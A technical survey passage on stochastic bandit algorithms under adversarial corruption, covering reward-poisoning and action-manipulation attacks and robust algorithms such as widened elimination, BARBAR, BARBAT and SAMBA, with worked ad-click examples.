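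*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studies an attacker that cannot edit rewards but can replace the learner's chosen arm with another. The learner receives a genuine reward from the substitute and credits it to the arm it meant to play. Suppose three ads have click rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and an intermediary wants to promote the second. Whenever the platform picks the first ad, the intermediary shows the third and reports its clicks as the first ad's. The platform then estimates the first ad's click rate at about 0.1.

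This attacker has less control, since it can choose which distribution the reward comes from but not the reward itself, yet it can still defeat UCB. Without knowing the means, it redirects every non-target choice to the arm that currently looks worst. UCB then plays the target in all but about log T rounds, which are the only rounds the attacker alters. The number of altered rounds grows roughly with the inverse square of the target's advantage over the worst arm, because a small advantage takes more data to detect.

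The attack fails if the target is the worst arm, because no substitute gives lower rewards. If the attacker replaces every choice of another arm with the worst arm, all the arms look the same, and UCB plays them about equally often. With ten arms, the attacker would then be altering nine rounds in ten. Liu and Lai prove that an attacker who alters on the order of log T rounds cannot make UCB play the worst arm more than T − O(T^α) times, for α below 9/(64K). This limit is weak, since with ten arms α is below 0.015 and T^α is only about 1.25 at ten million rounds. The theorem therefore separates the worst arm from other targets by growth rate, and the argument from identical-looking arms better indicates what an attacker could do in practice.

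### Which attacks need a strong adversary

The attackers in these papers act after the learner has chosen its arm. Jun and colleagues justify this assumption by citing large recommendation systems, which choose arms, collect rewards and update the learner in separate components. Someone who can tamper with the records as they pass between components sees both the arm and the reward.

Active arm elimination and UCB do not randomize, however, so a weak adversary needs the same amount of corruption as a strong one in both the elimination example and the attacks on UCB.

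For ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, the attacks of Jun and colleagues and of Zuo rely on seeing the arm. A weak adversary using the same method would have to lower the other arms' rewards in every round. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) gives a different method that works without seeing any choices. The adversary first sets all rewards to 0 for a while, so that every arm looks equally bad and the learner plays the best arm often enough to record many false zeros. It then sets the target arm's reward to 1 and the others to 0 for a second period, then stops. In the paper's simulation, with means of 0.9 and 0.8 and 50,000 rounds, altering the first 100 rounds was enough to make UCB and Thompson sampling almost never play the better arm afterwards, and altering the first 300 was enough for ε-greedy. This works out to nearly 5,000 in lost expected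 reward.

The number of rounds the adversary must alter depends on how much the algorithm explores later, since genuine rewards gradually dilute the false zeros. For UCB it is of order K log T / μ², where μ is the target's mean. For ε-greedy with a fixed exploration rate it is of order εT / μ up to logarithms, and the total corruption used by the strong attacker of Jun and colleagues is also proportional to εT. Xu and colleagues prove that altering a vanishing share of rounds can defeat any algorithm that has low regret on clean data, chooses arms using only their averages and play counts, favours higher averages, and plays arms that look inferior less often as their counts grow.

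Exp3 does not decide this way, and its guarantee holds against any weak adversary. In the simulated problem of Xu and colleagues, its regret bound of √(2KT ln K) is about 370. Measuring regret in true rewards adds at most twice the corruption, so with 100 altered rounds the true-reward regret is at most about 570. Exp3 recovers through importance weighting. After the attack ends, it rarely plays the better arm, but it gives each play proportionally more weight, so on average the arm's estimated total improves in every round.

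A strong adversary defeats Exp3 as well. In the two-arm example with means 0.9 and 0.5, suppose the adversary sets the better arm's reward to 0 only when the learner has drawn it. The learner faces an ordinary stochastic problem with means 0 and 0.5, in which Exp3's regret is at most about 1,665, so it plays the better arm at most 3,330 times on average. The total corruption is at most about 3,000 on average, yet the learner's true-reward regret is nearly 400,000. To produce the same observations, a weak adversary would have to set the better arm's reward to 0 in every round, for a total corruption of 900,000. With a total corruption of 3,000, it could cause a true-reward regret of no more than about 7,700.

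*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that reward poisoning works in general against any algorithm whose average regret per round vanishes in the adversarial model. The attacker can make the learner play a target arm in nearly every round while changing the rewards by a total that is a vanishing fraction of T. To withstand a strong adversary with a budget of 3,000 in this example, a learner would have to play an arm more than 3,300 times even though it had returned only zeros. If those zeros were genuine, the extra plays would add about 1,700 to its regret.

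## Algorithms for a known bound on the corruption

The confidence intervals in active arm elimination allow for chance variation but not for altered rewards. A designer who knows an upper bound on the corruption budget C can build that bound into the algorithm. A platform might get such a bound by auditing a sample of its traffic to estimate how many fake clicks get past its filters.

### Wider confidence intervals

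The simplest repair, from Lykouris and colleagues, adds C/n to the half-width of an arm's interval after n plays:

√(log(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n

The first term is the ordinary width, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

The adversary's changes to the n rewards received from an arm add up to at most C, so they move the arm's average by at most C/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every widened interval therefore still contains its arm's true mean, and the best arm is not eliminated, for the same reason as on clean data. The argument does not depend on whether the learner or the adversary acts first, so it also holds against a strong adversary.

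The algorithm drops an inferior arm once both terms are small compared with its gap Δ. This takes order log(KT/δ)/Δ² plays for the first term and only order C/Δ for the second. Wang and colleagues prove that 36 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 6C/Δ plays are enough. Each play adds Δ to the regret on average, so the corruption adds 6C per inferior arm whatever its gap, and the total regret is of order Σ log(KT/δ)/Δ + KC. Lykouris and colleagues had stated their theorem with the looser sum Σ (log(KT/δ) + C)/Δ, though they remarked that the C need not be divided by the gap. For ten ads, a million views, gaps of 0.1, δ = 0.01 and C = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the looser formula gives about 92,000, close to the largest possible loss of 100,000, while the tighter one gives about 11,900.

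Allowing for C increases the regret even if nobody alters the data, because the intervals are wider from the start. On clean data in the example, plain elimination drops the inferior ads after about 8,600 showings each, for a regret of about 7,700. With C = 1,000 in the widths, it drops them after about 38,100 showings each, for a regret of about 34,300. These calculations and those below treat each average as equal to its expected value.

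Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order KC against a strong adversary. Suppose the adversary hides the best arm's advantage whenever the learner plays that arm. Each such play uses Δ of the budget, so the adversary can do this for C/Δ plays. The learner does not know which arm has a hidden advantage, so it has to play every arm about C/Δ times, losing about C on each inferior arm. A weak adversary has to use Δ of its budget in every round, whichever arm the learner plays, so its budget runs out after C/Δ rounds and the learner loses only about C.

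For problems with very small gaps, the same paper adds a rule that stops eliminating arms after a set number of plays and splits the remaining rounds equally among the survivors. The regret is then of order √(KT log T) + KC, regardless of the gaps.

### A fast and a slow copy

To avoid paying for corruption that never comes, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of active arm elimination side by side. Each copy keeps its own averages, its own play counts and its own list of remaining arms. The fast copy uses ordinary intervals. The slow copy adds 2 log(8KT/δ)/n to each width, an allowance that grows only with the logarithm of T and does not depend on C. Each round goes as follows:

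1. The learner picks the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise.
2. It plays the arm that the chosen copy has played least among those remaining on that copy's list.
3. It adds the reward to that copy's records only, and drops any arm whose interval in that copy now lies below another's.
4. If the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. The fast copy's eliminations do not affect the slow copy.
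5. If the fast copy has no arms left when its turn comes, the learner plays any arm that the slow copy still keeps.

Step 5 covers the case in which an attack has made the fast copy drop the best arm. When the slow copy later removes the other arms, the fast copy's list is empty and the learner goes back to the best arm.

The random choice in step 1 protects the slow copy. A weak adversary commits to its changes before that choice, so each change reaches the slow copy's records with probability at most 1/C. On average the slow copy receives at most C × 1/C = 1 unit of corruption. The changes are not independent, because the adversary can adapt later ones to what has already happened. Lykouris and colleagues use an inequality for such dependent sequences to show that the slow copy receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01 this is about 7.6, well below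 the allowance of about 46 in the example, so the slow copy keeps the best arm.

The algorithm satisfies two regret bounds, each with probability at least 1 − δ. On clean data the regret is of order Σ log(KT/δ)/Δ, the ordinary rate, because the fast copy makes almost all the choices and the slow copy adds no more regret than a second run of elimination. With corruption up to C, the regret is of order K·C·Σ (log(KT/δ))²/Δ. The factor K·C comes from the time the slow copy takes to drop an inferior arm. It needs on the order of log(KT/δ)/Δ² plays of that arm, but it moves only once in C rounds, and as few as one in K of its moves may go to the arm. Meanwhile the fast copy may play the arm in every round. The second logarithm comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for single runs. Since the delay does not depend on the amount of corruption in the records, the argument that separated C from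 the gap in widened elimination does not apply here.

In the running example, the algorithm's bound is useful without corruption but vacuous with it. With C = 1,000 and no corruption, the algorithm loses about 8,300 clicks, against 34,300 for widened elimination. The corrupted bound is about 390 million even without constants, though no learner can lose more than 100,000. The algorithm itself also fails under corruption. A weak adversary can make the fast copy drop the best ad by hiding that ad's clicks for its first 570 or so showings, which uses about 285 of the adversary's budget of 1,000. The slow copy cannot reverse this within the million views, and the regret is about 99,900. To drop the inferior ads, the slow copy needs about 10,900 plays of each ad, or about 109,000 moves, and at one move per thousand rounds that takes over a hundred million page views. With a billion views, it would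 drop them after about 140 million, and the algorithm would lose about 14 million clicks instead of 100 million.

Against a strong adversary the protection disappears. Once the fast copy has dropped the best ad, only the slow copy can show it, so an adversary that sees the choice can use its entire budget to corrupt the slow copy's records. Wang and colleagues simulated strong attacks with budgets of 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 over 200,000 rounds, using ten arms with means from 0.9 down to 0.45. The fast-slow algorithm did poorly, and they report that widened elimination kept its regret sublinear. Sublinear regret at the largest budget is hard to explain with the widths printed in the paper. After 20,000 plays of each arm, C/n alone is 0.45, as large as the biggest gap, so widened elimination should still be playing all ten arms equally at the end. Its advantage there probably comes from not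 settling on a bad arm, unless the simulations used narrower widths than the printed ones.

### Longer phases

Gupta and colleagues suggest diluting the corruption with extra plays that add little regret. Elimination runs in phases, with increasingly precise estimates of the remaining arms' means. The learner lengthens each phase by playing the current leading arm many extra times, randomly mixed with plays of the other arms. A weak adversary then cannot tell which rounds will supply data on a given arm, so the learner never sees most of the adversary's changes to that arm's rewards.

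Suppose the learner needs to show each of ten ads 2,000 times in a phase, and the adversary uses its whole budget of 1,000 in that phase on one inferior ad. If the learner shows the ads in a fixed rotation, the adversary can put all its changes in rounds when that ad is shown and move the ad's average by 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. If the learner shuffles the same 20,000 showings, only about a tenth of the changes fall in those rounds, and the average moves by about 0.05. If it also adds 80,000 showings of the leading ad, the fraction drops to about a fiftieth, and the average moves by about 0.01. The extra showings add no regret if the leader is the best ad. Widened elimination, by contrast, reduces the effect of corruption by playing every remaining arm more often, which is why its regret contains KC.

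Gupta and colleagues state a regret of order C + Σ 1/Δ, omitting logarithms, but only sketch the proof. Their length for phase m, of order C + 2^m log(K/δ), seems too short for the claimed accuracy of 2^−m. By their lemma, corruption can move an average by up to 2C/N in a phase of N rounds, which is below 2^−m only when N is at least 2C × 2^m. Phases of that length still give nearly the same result. The leader in phase m has a gap of at most order 2^−m, so its extra plays add regret of order C per phase. After about log₂(1/Δ_min) phases, where Δ_min is the smallest gap, the leader is the best arm. The regret is then of order C log(1/Δ_min) plus the usual sum of inverse gaps.

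Knowing C was a greater advantage in 2019, when the best algorithm that did not know C had a KC term in its regret. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes the factor K from this term, up to a logarithm, without requiring knowledge of C.

### When the assumed bound is wrong

In practice the designer guesses C. The guarantee for widened elimination holds whenever the guess is at least the true C, but the regret depends on the guess. Suppose the true budget in the running example is 1,000. The table gives the approximate regret of widened elimination for several assumed bounds, first on clean data and then when the adversary uses up to the full budget to lower the best ad's observed clicks.

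| Assumed bound | No corruption | Adversary with a budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain elimination) | 7,700 | 99,900 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 99,900 |
| 1,000 | 34,300 | 45,800 |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |

With an assumed bound of 10,000, the intervals are still too wide to separate the ads when the million views run out. The algorithm has shown each of the ten ads 100,000 times, which is no better than picking at random. The same happens with any assumed bound above about 3,500. Guarantees for linear models can have the same weakness. In *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026), the designer supplies a limit on the corruption, and the regret bound grows with that limit, however little corruption occurs.

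If the algorithm assumes a corruption bound of 100, the adversary can hide every click on the best ad until the algorithm drops it, after about 1,350 showings. This uses about 675 of the adversary's corruption budget of 1,000. Wang and colleagues warn that regret can become linear once the true corruption exceeds the assumed bound, as happens in this attack.

The algorithm can still work when the corruption somewhat exceeds the assumed bound. If that bound is 100, an adversary needs a total of about 420 to eliminate the best ad, even if it also raises another ad's clicks, because it has to overcome the true gap, the allowance for chance and the widening of both intervals. Between 100 and 420, the best ad would normally survive, although the theorem no longer guarantees it. Untargeted corruption is also much less dangerous. If 1,000 units of error were spread evenly over the million rounds,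 they would shift each average by about 0.001, far too little to hide a gap of 0.1, and the regret would stay near 11,000. A designer who relies on this is assuming that nobody is targeting the best ad in the opening phase.

A wrong guess affects the fast-slow algorithm differently. An assumed bound of 10,000 does no harm on clean data, since the slow copy just runs less often, but any correction takes ten times as long. With an assumed bound of 100, the slow copy runs ten times as often as it should and receives about 10 units of corruption on average. The inequality of Lykouris and colleagues then gives a high-probability limit of about 30 units, which is within the allowance of 46, so the slow copy keeps the best ad. Correction takes about 11 million views, compared with more than 100 million under the right bound. Guessing low is therefore better than guessing high here, as long as the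 slow copy's corruption stays within its allowance, but neither guess leads to a correction within a million views.

With longer phases, a wrong guess of the bound has plausible effects that nobody has proved. If a phase is long enough that 100 units of corruption can shift an average by only 0.01, then 1,000 units could shift it by 0.1, which could hide the whole gap. An assumed bound of 10,000 would make the phases ten times as long, and the learner would lose clicks on the extra showings only while the leading ad was inferior.

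Wang and colleagues propose √(T/K) as a default for widened elimination when the designer has no estimate of C. Regret is then of order √(KT), up to logarithms, as long as the true corruption stays below a threshold of the same order as the default. Above that threshold, regret can be linear in T. In the example, the default is 316 and gives a regret of about 17,200 on clean data. An adversary would need a total corruption of about 1,000 to eliminate the best ad, so with a true budget of 1,000, whether that ad survived would depend on chance variation in roughly the first thousand showings of each ad.

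## Elimination algorithms for an unknown amount of corruption

Widened elimination depends on the designer's guess of how much corruption will occur. If the guess is too high, the algorithm loses clicks on clean data, and if it is too low, an attacker can sometimes make the algorithm remove the best ad permanently. Budget-agnostic algorithms need no guess, and their regret depends on the corruption that actually occurs. Lykouris and colleagues run many copies of elimination, each suited to a different amount of corruption. Gupta and colleagues use a single copy that never drops an arm permanently.

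### A copy of elimination for every level of corruption

The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues extends their fast-slow pair to about log₂ T copies, which they call layers. A million rounds need about 20 layers. Like the fast and slow copies, each layer has its own records and its own list of arms. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner picks layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. The tiny probability left over goes to layer 1.
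2. It plays the arm that layer ℓ has played least among those on the layer's list, and adds the reward to that layer's records only.
3. If an arm's interval in layer ℓ now lies below another's, the learner drops that arm from layer ℓ and from every lower-numbered layer.
4. If the list of layer ℓ was already empty, the learner instead plays any arm from the lowest-numbered layer that still has one.

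Every layer uses the same confidence widths, √(L/n) + L/n, where L = log(4KT log T/δ). In the running example with δ = 0.01, L is about 25, so the L/n term allows for about 25 units of corruption in a layer's records. The algorithm does not use C.

Suppose the adversary's budget is 1,000. Layer 10 runs in one round out of 1,024, so on average it receives less than one unit of corruption. By the subsampling argument for the slow copy, it receives only order log T with high probability, which its widths cover. The same holds for every higher layer, so layers 10 and up keep the best arm. Layers 1 to 9 may receive more corruption than their widths cover, so they may drop the best arm. But when layer 10 drops an inferior arm, so do layers 1 to 9. Once layer 10 has dropped every inferior arm, each lower layer's list is either empty or contains only the best arm, and the learner plays the best arm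 whenever it picks a layer with an empty list. The learner does not need to know C, because for any C the first layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C runs at least half as often as a layer tuned exactly to C.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

Σ (K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T) · log(KT/δ) / Δ

C multiplies both K and the sum of inverse gaps because, as in the fast-slow algorithm, the lower layers can keep playing an inferior arm until the slow protecting layer rejects it. On clean data, the bound is log T times larger than that of ordinary elimination because each of the log T layers may have to reject every inferior arm using its own records.

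That overhead is large in the running example of ten ads and a million views. Each layer needs about 11,000 plays of each ad, or 110,000 moves, to single out the best one. Layer 1 gets there near round 220,000, layer 2 near 440,000 and layer 3 near 880,000. The remaining layers share an eighth of the rounds and are still showing all ten ads equally at the end. The total loss is about 41,000 clicks on clean data, against 7,700 for plain elimination. (As before, these figures treat each average as equal to its expected value.)

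An adversary with a budget of 1,000 can do more damage. It can use about 820 units to hide the best ad's clicks and add clicks to one rival until layer 2 drops the best ad. Layer 1 then drops it too. The same attack on layer 3 would take about 1,650 units, which is more than the budget. Layers 1 and 2 show inferior ads until layer 3 corrects them near round 880,000, and the loss is about 88,000 clicks. The fast-slow algorithm, which is given C = 1,000, loses 99,900.

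For large C the bound exceeds T and is vacuous. Lykouris and colleagues sketch a variant whose pseudo-regret stays sublinear in this case. It fixes a constant a below 1/2 and replaces all layers from number a·log₂ T upwards with a single layer, which runs with probability T^−a. That layer uses SAPO, an algorithm by Auer and Chiang that initially treats rewards as stochastic and switches to an adversarial method if its tests indicate that they are not. The guarantee above then holds for C up to T^a, and for larger C the pseudo-regret is at most of order T^(1/2+a). For example, with a = 1/4 and a million rounds, the original guarantee holds for C up to about 32, and the bound for larger C is about 31,600 before constants and logarithms.

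### BARBAR: fewer plays instead of elimination

BARBAR, the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, gives arms that look bad fewer plays but never stops playing them. The name stands for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It needs T and the failure probability δ, but not C. It first sets

λ = 1024 · ln((8K/δ) · log₂ T)

and gives every arm an estimated gap of 1. It then works in phases. In phase m, with Δ̂_i for arm i's estimated gap from the phase before, it does the following:

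1. Plan n_i = λ/Δ̂_i² plays for each arm i.
2. Set the length of the phase to N_m, the sum of these numbers.
3. In each of the N_m rounds, draw arm i with probability n_i/N_m and play it.
4. Afterwards, compute r_i, the total reward from arm i in this phase divided by n_i.
5. Compute r*, the largest value of r_i − Δ̂_i/16 over all arms.
6. Set arm i's new estimated gap to r* − r_i, or to 2^−m if that is larger.

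Step 1 uses the fact that distinguishing two means that differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² plays. An arm with an estimated gap of 0.5 gets 4λ plays, and one with an estimated gap of 0.1 gets 100λ. Even an arm with an estimated gap of 1 gets λ plays, enough to detect a good arm that was misjudged.

The random draw in step 3 protects arms with few plays, as the shuffled phases do when C is known. On average, only a fraction n_i/N_m of a weak adversary's changes to arm i reach the learner. In step 5, the learner subtracts a margin of error before comparing arms, so that a rarely played arm with a lucky average does not set too high a standard for the others.

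The floor of 2^−m in step 6 limits every arm to λ·4^m plays in the next phase. The arm that determines r* is always at the floor, so at least one arm gets that many. Phase m therefore lasts between λ·4^(m−1) and K·λ·4^(m−1) rounds. Since r_i uses only the latest phase's rewards, bad data affect later phases only by changing how many plays the learner plans.

### Why the effect of corruption fades

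The proof tracks the error in the estimated gaps from phase to phase. Let C_m be the largest total change to any single arm's rewards in phase m. With probability at least 1 − δ, every r_i in every phase is within 2C_m/N_m + Δ̂_i/16 of the arm's true mean. The first term bounds the effect of corruption, averaged over the phase. The second bounds chance variation, which the factor 1024 = 4 × 16² in λ keeps to at most a sixteenth of the estimated gap.

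The new estimated gap therefore contains an error from this phase's corruption and a small fraction of the old estimated gap. If corruption made the old estimate wrong, at most an eighth of that error carries over to the next phase, a sixty-fourth to the phase after that, and so on. Gupta and colleagues collect these leftovers in the *discounted corruption rate*:

ρ_m = Σ_{s ≤ m} 2C_s / (8^(m−s) · N_s)

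Suppose the adversary makes 10,000 units of change in a phase of a million rounds and then stops. The rate is 0.02 after that phase, 0.0025 after the next and 0.0003 after the one following. Two inequalities, proved one phase at a time, then bound the estimated gap of every arm:

Δ/2 − 3ρ_m − (3/4)·2^−m ≤ Δ̂ ≤ 2(Δ + 2^−m + ρ_m)

For the regret only the lower limit matters, since an inferior arm gets too many plays when its estimated gap is too small. There are three cases for an inferior arm in phase m:

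- If Δ ≤ 4/2^m, the phase is so early that the arm can get at most 4λ/Δ² plays, whatever its estimate.
- If Δ is larger than that and ρ_{m−1} is below Δ/32, the estimated gap is at least Δ/32. The arm gets at most 1024λ/Δ² plays.
- If ρ_{m−1} is at least Δ/32, the arm may get as many as λ·4^(m−1) plays, but each of them loses at most 32ρ_{m−1}.

In the first two cases the arm adds order λ/Δ to the regret in each phase, and there are at most log₂ T phases. The third case gives the corruption term. The maximum number of plays grows fourfold per phase, while the contribution of old corruption to ρ shrinks eightfold, so the possible loss halves with every phase. Summed over all later phases, corruption C_s in phase s costs order C_s for each inferior arm. The theorem follows by adding up the arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret on true rewards is of order

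K·C + Σ (log T / Δ) · log((K/δ) · log T)

Gupta and colleagues bound the average regret by setting δ = 1/T, which gives a bound of K times the expected corruption plus Σ log²(KT)/Δ. One logarithm comes from the number of phases and the other from λ.

In BARBAR's regret bound, corruption is an added term instead of a multiplier on the sum of inverse gaps, as it is for the multi-layer algorithm. This matters most when gaps are small. When every gap is about √(K/T), the hardest case for clean data, BARBAR's bound stays of order √(KT), up to logarithms, as long as C is at most of order √(T/K). The multi-layer algorithm's bound is of order K^1.5·C·√T, which is worse than the clean rate even when C = 1.

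### An attack that really costs KC

BARBAR can actually incur the factor K in its regret bound. Gupta and colleagues show this with an example in which one arm always pays 1 and the other K − 1 arms always pay 0. Without corruption, BARBAR plays the good arm in almost every round of a late phase. An adversary then sets that arm's reward to 0 for one whole phase, so every arm appears to pay nothing. All estimated gaps fall to their minimum value, and BARBAR plays every arm the maximum number of times in the next phase.

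With ten arms and λ = 12,270, the fifth phase lasts about 3.25 million rounds, and each bad arm is played in about 12,500 of them. Setting the good arm's reward to zero throughout the phase takes 3.25 million corruption. In the sixth phase, each arm is then played 1,024λ, or about 12.6 million, times, and the nine bad arms together add about 113 million to the regret, which is 35 times the corruption. With twenty arms, it would be about 70 times the corruption, because the regret is roughly 4(K − 1)C.

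The adversary gains here because the estimates determine the length of the phase. Its attack adds more than a hundred million plays as well as redistributing the others. Without the attack, the sixth phase would have been about a tenth as long.

Gupta and colleagues left open whether an unknown C must cost KC, but showed that the K disappears if the learner has certain extra information:

- If all the corruption comes in an opening stretch of unknown length C, the learner can restart plain elimination in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Only runs that begin within the stretch can go wrong, and the last of them ends by about round 2C.
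- If the learner knows the smallest gap Δ, it can play last phase's winner 4^m times in phase m and every other arm λ/Δ² times. To install a wrong winner, the adversary needs corruption proportional to the loss that the winner will cause.
- If the learner knows the best arm's mean, an attack on the best arm no longer lowers the standard for the others. The learner compares each arm with the known mean, and never lets an estimated gap fall by more than half in one phase.

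### BARBAR on a million page views

For ten ads, a million views and δ = 0.01, λ is about 12,270. The table shows how BARBAR behaves on uncorrupted data with gaps of 0.1.

| Phase | Estimated gap of every ad | Planned showings per ad | Length of phase | Views by end of phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12,270 | 122,700 | 122,700 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 49,070 | 490,700 | 613,400 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 196,300 | 1,963,000 | 2,576,000 |
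| 4 | 1/8 | 785,100 | 7,851,000 | 10,427,000 |

The first two phases use about 613,000 views, and the third would need nearly two million. When the million views run out, BARBAR is still showing all ten ads equally often, because a true gap of 0.1 is below the floor in every phase so far. It loses 90,000 clicks, the same as picking ads at random, and a corruption of 1,000 would make no difference. It would first favour the best ad in phase 5, after more than ten million views. Plain elimination drops the inferior ads after about 8,600 showings each.

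The constants in the proof are even worse. They give a regret bound on clean data of 2 × 32² × λ × log₂ T × Σ 1/Δ, which is about 45 billion clicks in the example. This bound would fall below the loss from always showing a wrong ad only after about a trillion views.

Gupta and colleagues chose their constants to make the proof short, and these constants do not affect a result stated in order notation. The number 16 makes the errors shrink eightfold per phase, more than enough to offset the fourfold growth of the phases, but it also puts a factor of 16² into λ. A practitioner would treat λ as a tuning parameter. Replacing 1024 by 4 gives λ ≈ 48, and the four equal phases then end after about 41,000 views. The loss is about 21,000 clicks on clean data. An adversary that uses a budget of 1,000 to hide the best ad's clicks in the fourth phase raises the loss to about 27,000, compared with 45,800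 for widened elimination with the correct C. These figures ignore chance variation, which is considerable in the first phases when λ is this small, and the theorem no longer applies. BARBAR's reported performance on a problem of this size therefore depends on the λ used.

### BARBAT: phases of fixed length

BARBAT, which Hu and Chen presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, stops the adversary from making phases longer. Its name adds "Best Arm gets Trust" to "Bad Arms get Recourse". An earlier version of the work, Hu and Chen (2025), *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, gives the algorithm and its constants in full. It makes four changes to BARBAR:

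- Phase m always has K·λ_m·4^(m−1) rounds, rounded up, whatever the rewards were.
- The arm with the highest average in the previous phase gets all the rounds that remain after each other arm has had its λ_m/Δ̂² plays.
- The failure probability δ_m shrinks from phase to phase, instead of staying the same throughout. As a result λ_m = 256 ln(4K/δ_m) starts small and grows slowly, and the algorithm does not need to know T.
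- The learner caps each r_i at 1. In BARBAR it can exceed 1 if an arm happens to get more plays than planned. Estimated gaps can then exceed 1 too, and arms can get fewer than the λ plays that the proof assumes.

The attack with one good arm no longer works when phase lengths are fixed. To erase what the learner knows, the adversary still has to zero the good arm for a whole phase, which takes corruption equal to the phase length. The next phase is at most 14/3 times as long, so the learner loses at most 14/3 times that corruption during it, regardless of the number of arms. In general, the inferior arms that corruption makes look good now share a fixed number of rounds, whereas in BARBAR each of them could be pulled its own maximum number of times.

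The leading arm can be an inferior one even on clean data, and then the extra rounds are wasted. Without corruption, this can happen only in the first log₂(8/Δ) phases or so, where Δ is the smallest gap. Because λ_m is still small in those phases, the waste does not grow with T. Ghaffari and colleagues, who independently proposed fixed phase lengths in 2024, kept one failure probability throughout, and their bound contains K log²T/Δ with the smallest gap in place of a sum over the arms. The expected regret of BARBAT is of order

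C + Σ log T · log(KT) / Δ_i + K · log(1/Δ) · log(K/Δ) / Δ

where Δ_i is the gap of arm i and Δ the smallest gap. The last term charges all K arms at the smallest gap, so a single close competitor can make it large. It matters less and less as T grows.

These changes do not help in the running example. With the printed constants, BARBAT's first three phases take about 970,000 views, and the fourth would take another 3.3 million. BARBAT shows all ten ads equally often for about the first 4.2 million views. That is less than half of BARBAR's ten million, but the loss over a million views is again 90,000 clicks.

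Both algorithms need very little computation. The probabilities stay the same throughout a phase, so the learner just draws an arm and adds its reward to a total each round, and it recomputes its estimates at most log₂ T times. When V learners, such as servers on one platform, face the same arms, Hu and Chen let each run its own part of every phase and share its totals when the phase ends. This cuts the regret per learner by a factor of about V and takes about V log(VT) messages in total.

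They also cover a platform that receives click data in a limited number of batches, for example once a day. With fewer than about log T batches, corruption adds more to the regret bound. With five batches, the bound multiplies C by T^(1/8), which is about 5.6 for a million views, and multiplies the gap terms by √T. Hu and Chen prove a lower bound that also grows with a power of T for batch schedules fixed in advance, but it does not match the upper bound when there are few batches.

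### SAMBA: small changes after every reward

Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, try to remove BARBAR's second logarithm. They analyse an existing algorithm called SAMBA, which Walton and Denisov designed for random rewards without corruption in mind. SAMBA keeps no averages or counts. It stores only the current probability of each arm, starting from 1/K, and calls the arm with the highest probability the leader. After each play, it uses the reward R and a step size α as follows:

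- If it played an arm a other than the leader, it raises that arm's probability p_a by α·p_a·R.
- If it played the leader, it lowers the probability of every other arm a by α·p_a²·R/p_lead, where p_lead is the leader's probability.
- The leader's probability absorbs the difference, so that the total stays at 1.

With α = 0.05, a click on an ad with probability 0.1 raises that probability to 0.105. A click on a leader with probability 0.5 lowers the other ad's probability from 0.1 to 0.099. A visit without a click changes nothing. Because these rules implicitly use importance weights, the average change in the other ad's probability p_a is α·p_a² times the difference between the two click rates. If the leader's click rate is 0.5 and the other ad's is 0.4, the other ad's probability falls by 0.00005 per round on average.

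Since the probabilities are the algorithm's only memory, each corrupted reward affects them just once. Suppose the best arm has a probability of at least 1/2 and the adversary makes a change of size c. According to Liu and colleagues, the combined probability of the other arms returns to its earlier level within 4c/Δ rounds on average. For a single false click and a gap of 0.1, that is 40 rounds. When the best arm is not the leader, a similar argument shows that corruption delays its rise by a number of rounds proportional to c. The total expected regret on true rewards is of order

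K log T / Δ + C / Δ

where Δ is again the smallest gap. The published paper outlines the proof and leaves the details to an extended version.

Liu and colleagues call this bound asymptotically optimal because it grows like log T + C. That is right when K and the gap Δ are fixed, but the bound depends on the gap more than log T + C suggests. Its corruption term is C/Δ, while BARBAR's is KC. The two terms are equal in the running example, where K and 1/Δ are both 10. SAMBA's term is smaller with a hundred ads and the same gap, and larger with ten ads and a gap of 0.01.

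Second, the theorem requires α < Δ/(r* − Δ), where r* is the best arm's mean. This limit is 0.25 in the example, but a designer does not usually know the gap. Setting α to a lower bound on the smallest gap is always safe, but a small α slows learning. The leading term of Walton and Denisov's clean-data bound is K log T/(αΔ), which is of order K log T/Δ only if α is treated as a constant. For α = 0.05 this term is about 27,600 in the example. Since α must shrink with the gap, the true dependence is closer to K log T/Δ². The learner therefore does not need to know C but does need a lower bound on Δ, while BARBAR and BARBAT need neither.

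Unlike BARBAT, SAMBA also requires a single best arm. In its corruption model, the adversary changes an arm's mean reward before the learner draws an arm, and the budget measures the change in the mean. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the adversary more powerful than the usual adversary with the same C. For instance, it can turn some clicks into non-clicks and equally many non-clicks into clicks without using any of the budget, because the mean stays the same.

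SAMBA needs at most order K additions and multiplications per round. Liu and colleagues timed several algorithms on 100,000 rounds with nine arms. SAMBA took 2.3 seconds, the fast-slow algorithm 1.3 and BARBAR 0.7. An online mirror descent method, which solves an optimisation problem in every round, took 1,733 seconds. Much of that difference is probably due to the solver. For Tsallis-INF, a prominent method of the same kind, the optimisation reduces to finding one number per round, which a purpose-built routine does quickly.

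### Whether the factor K is gone

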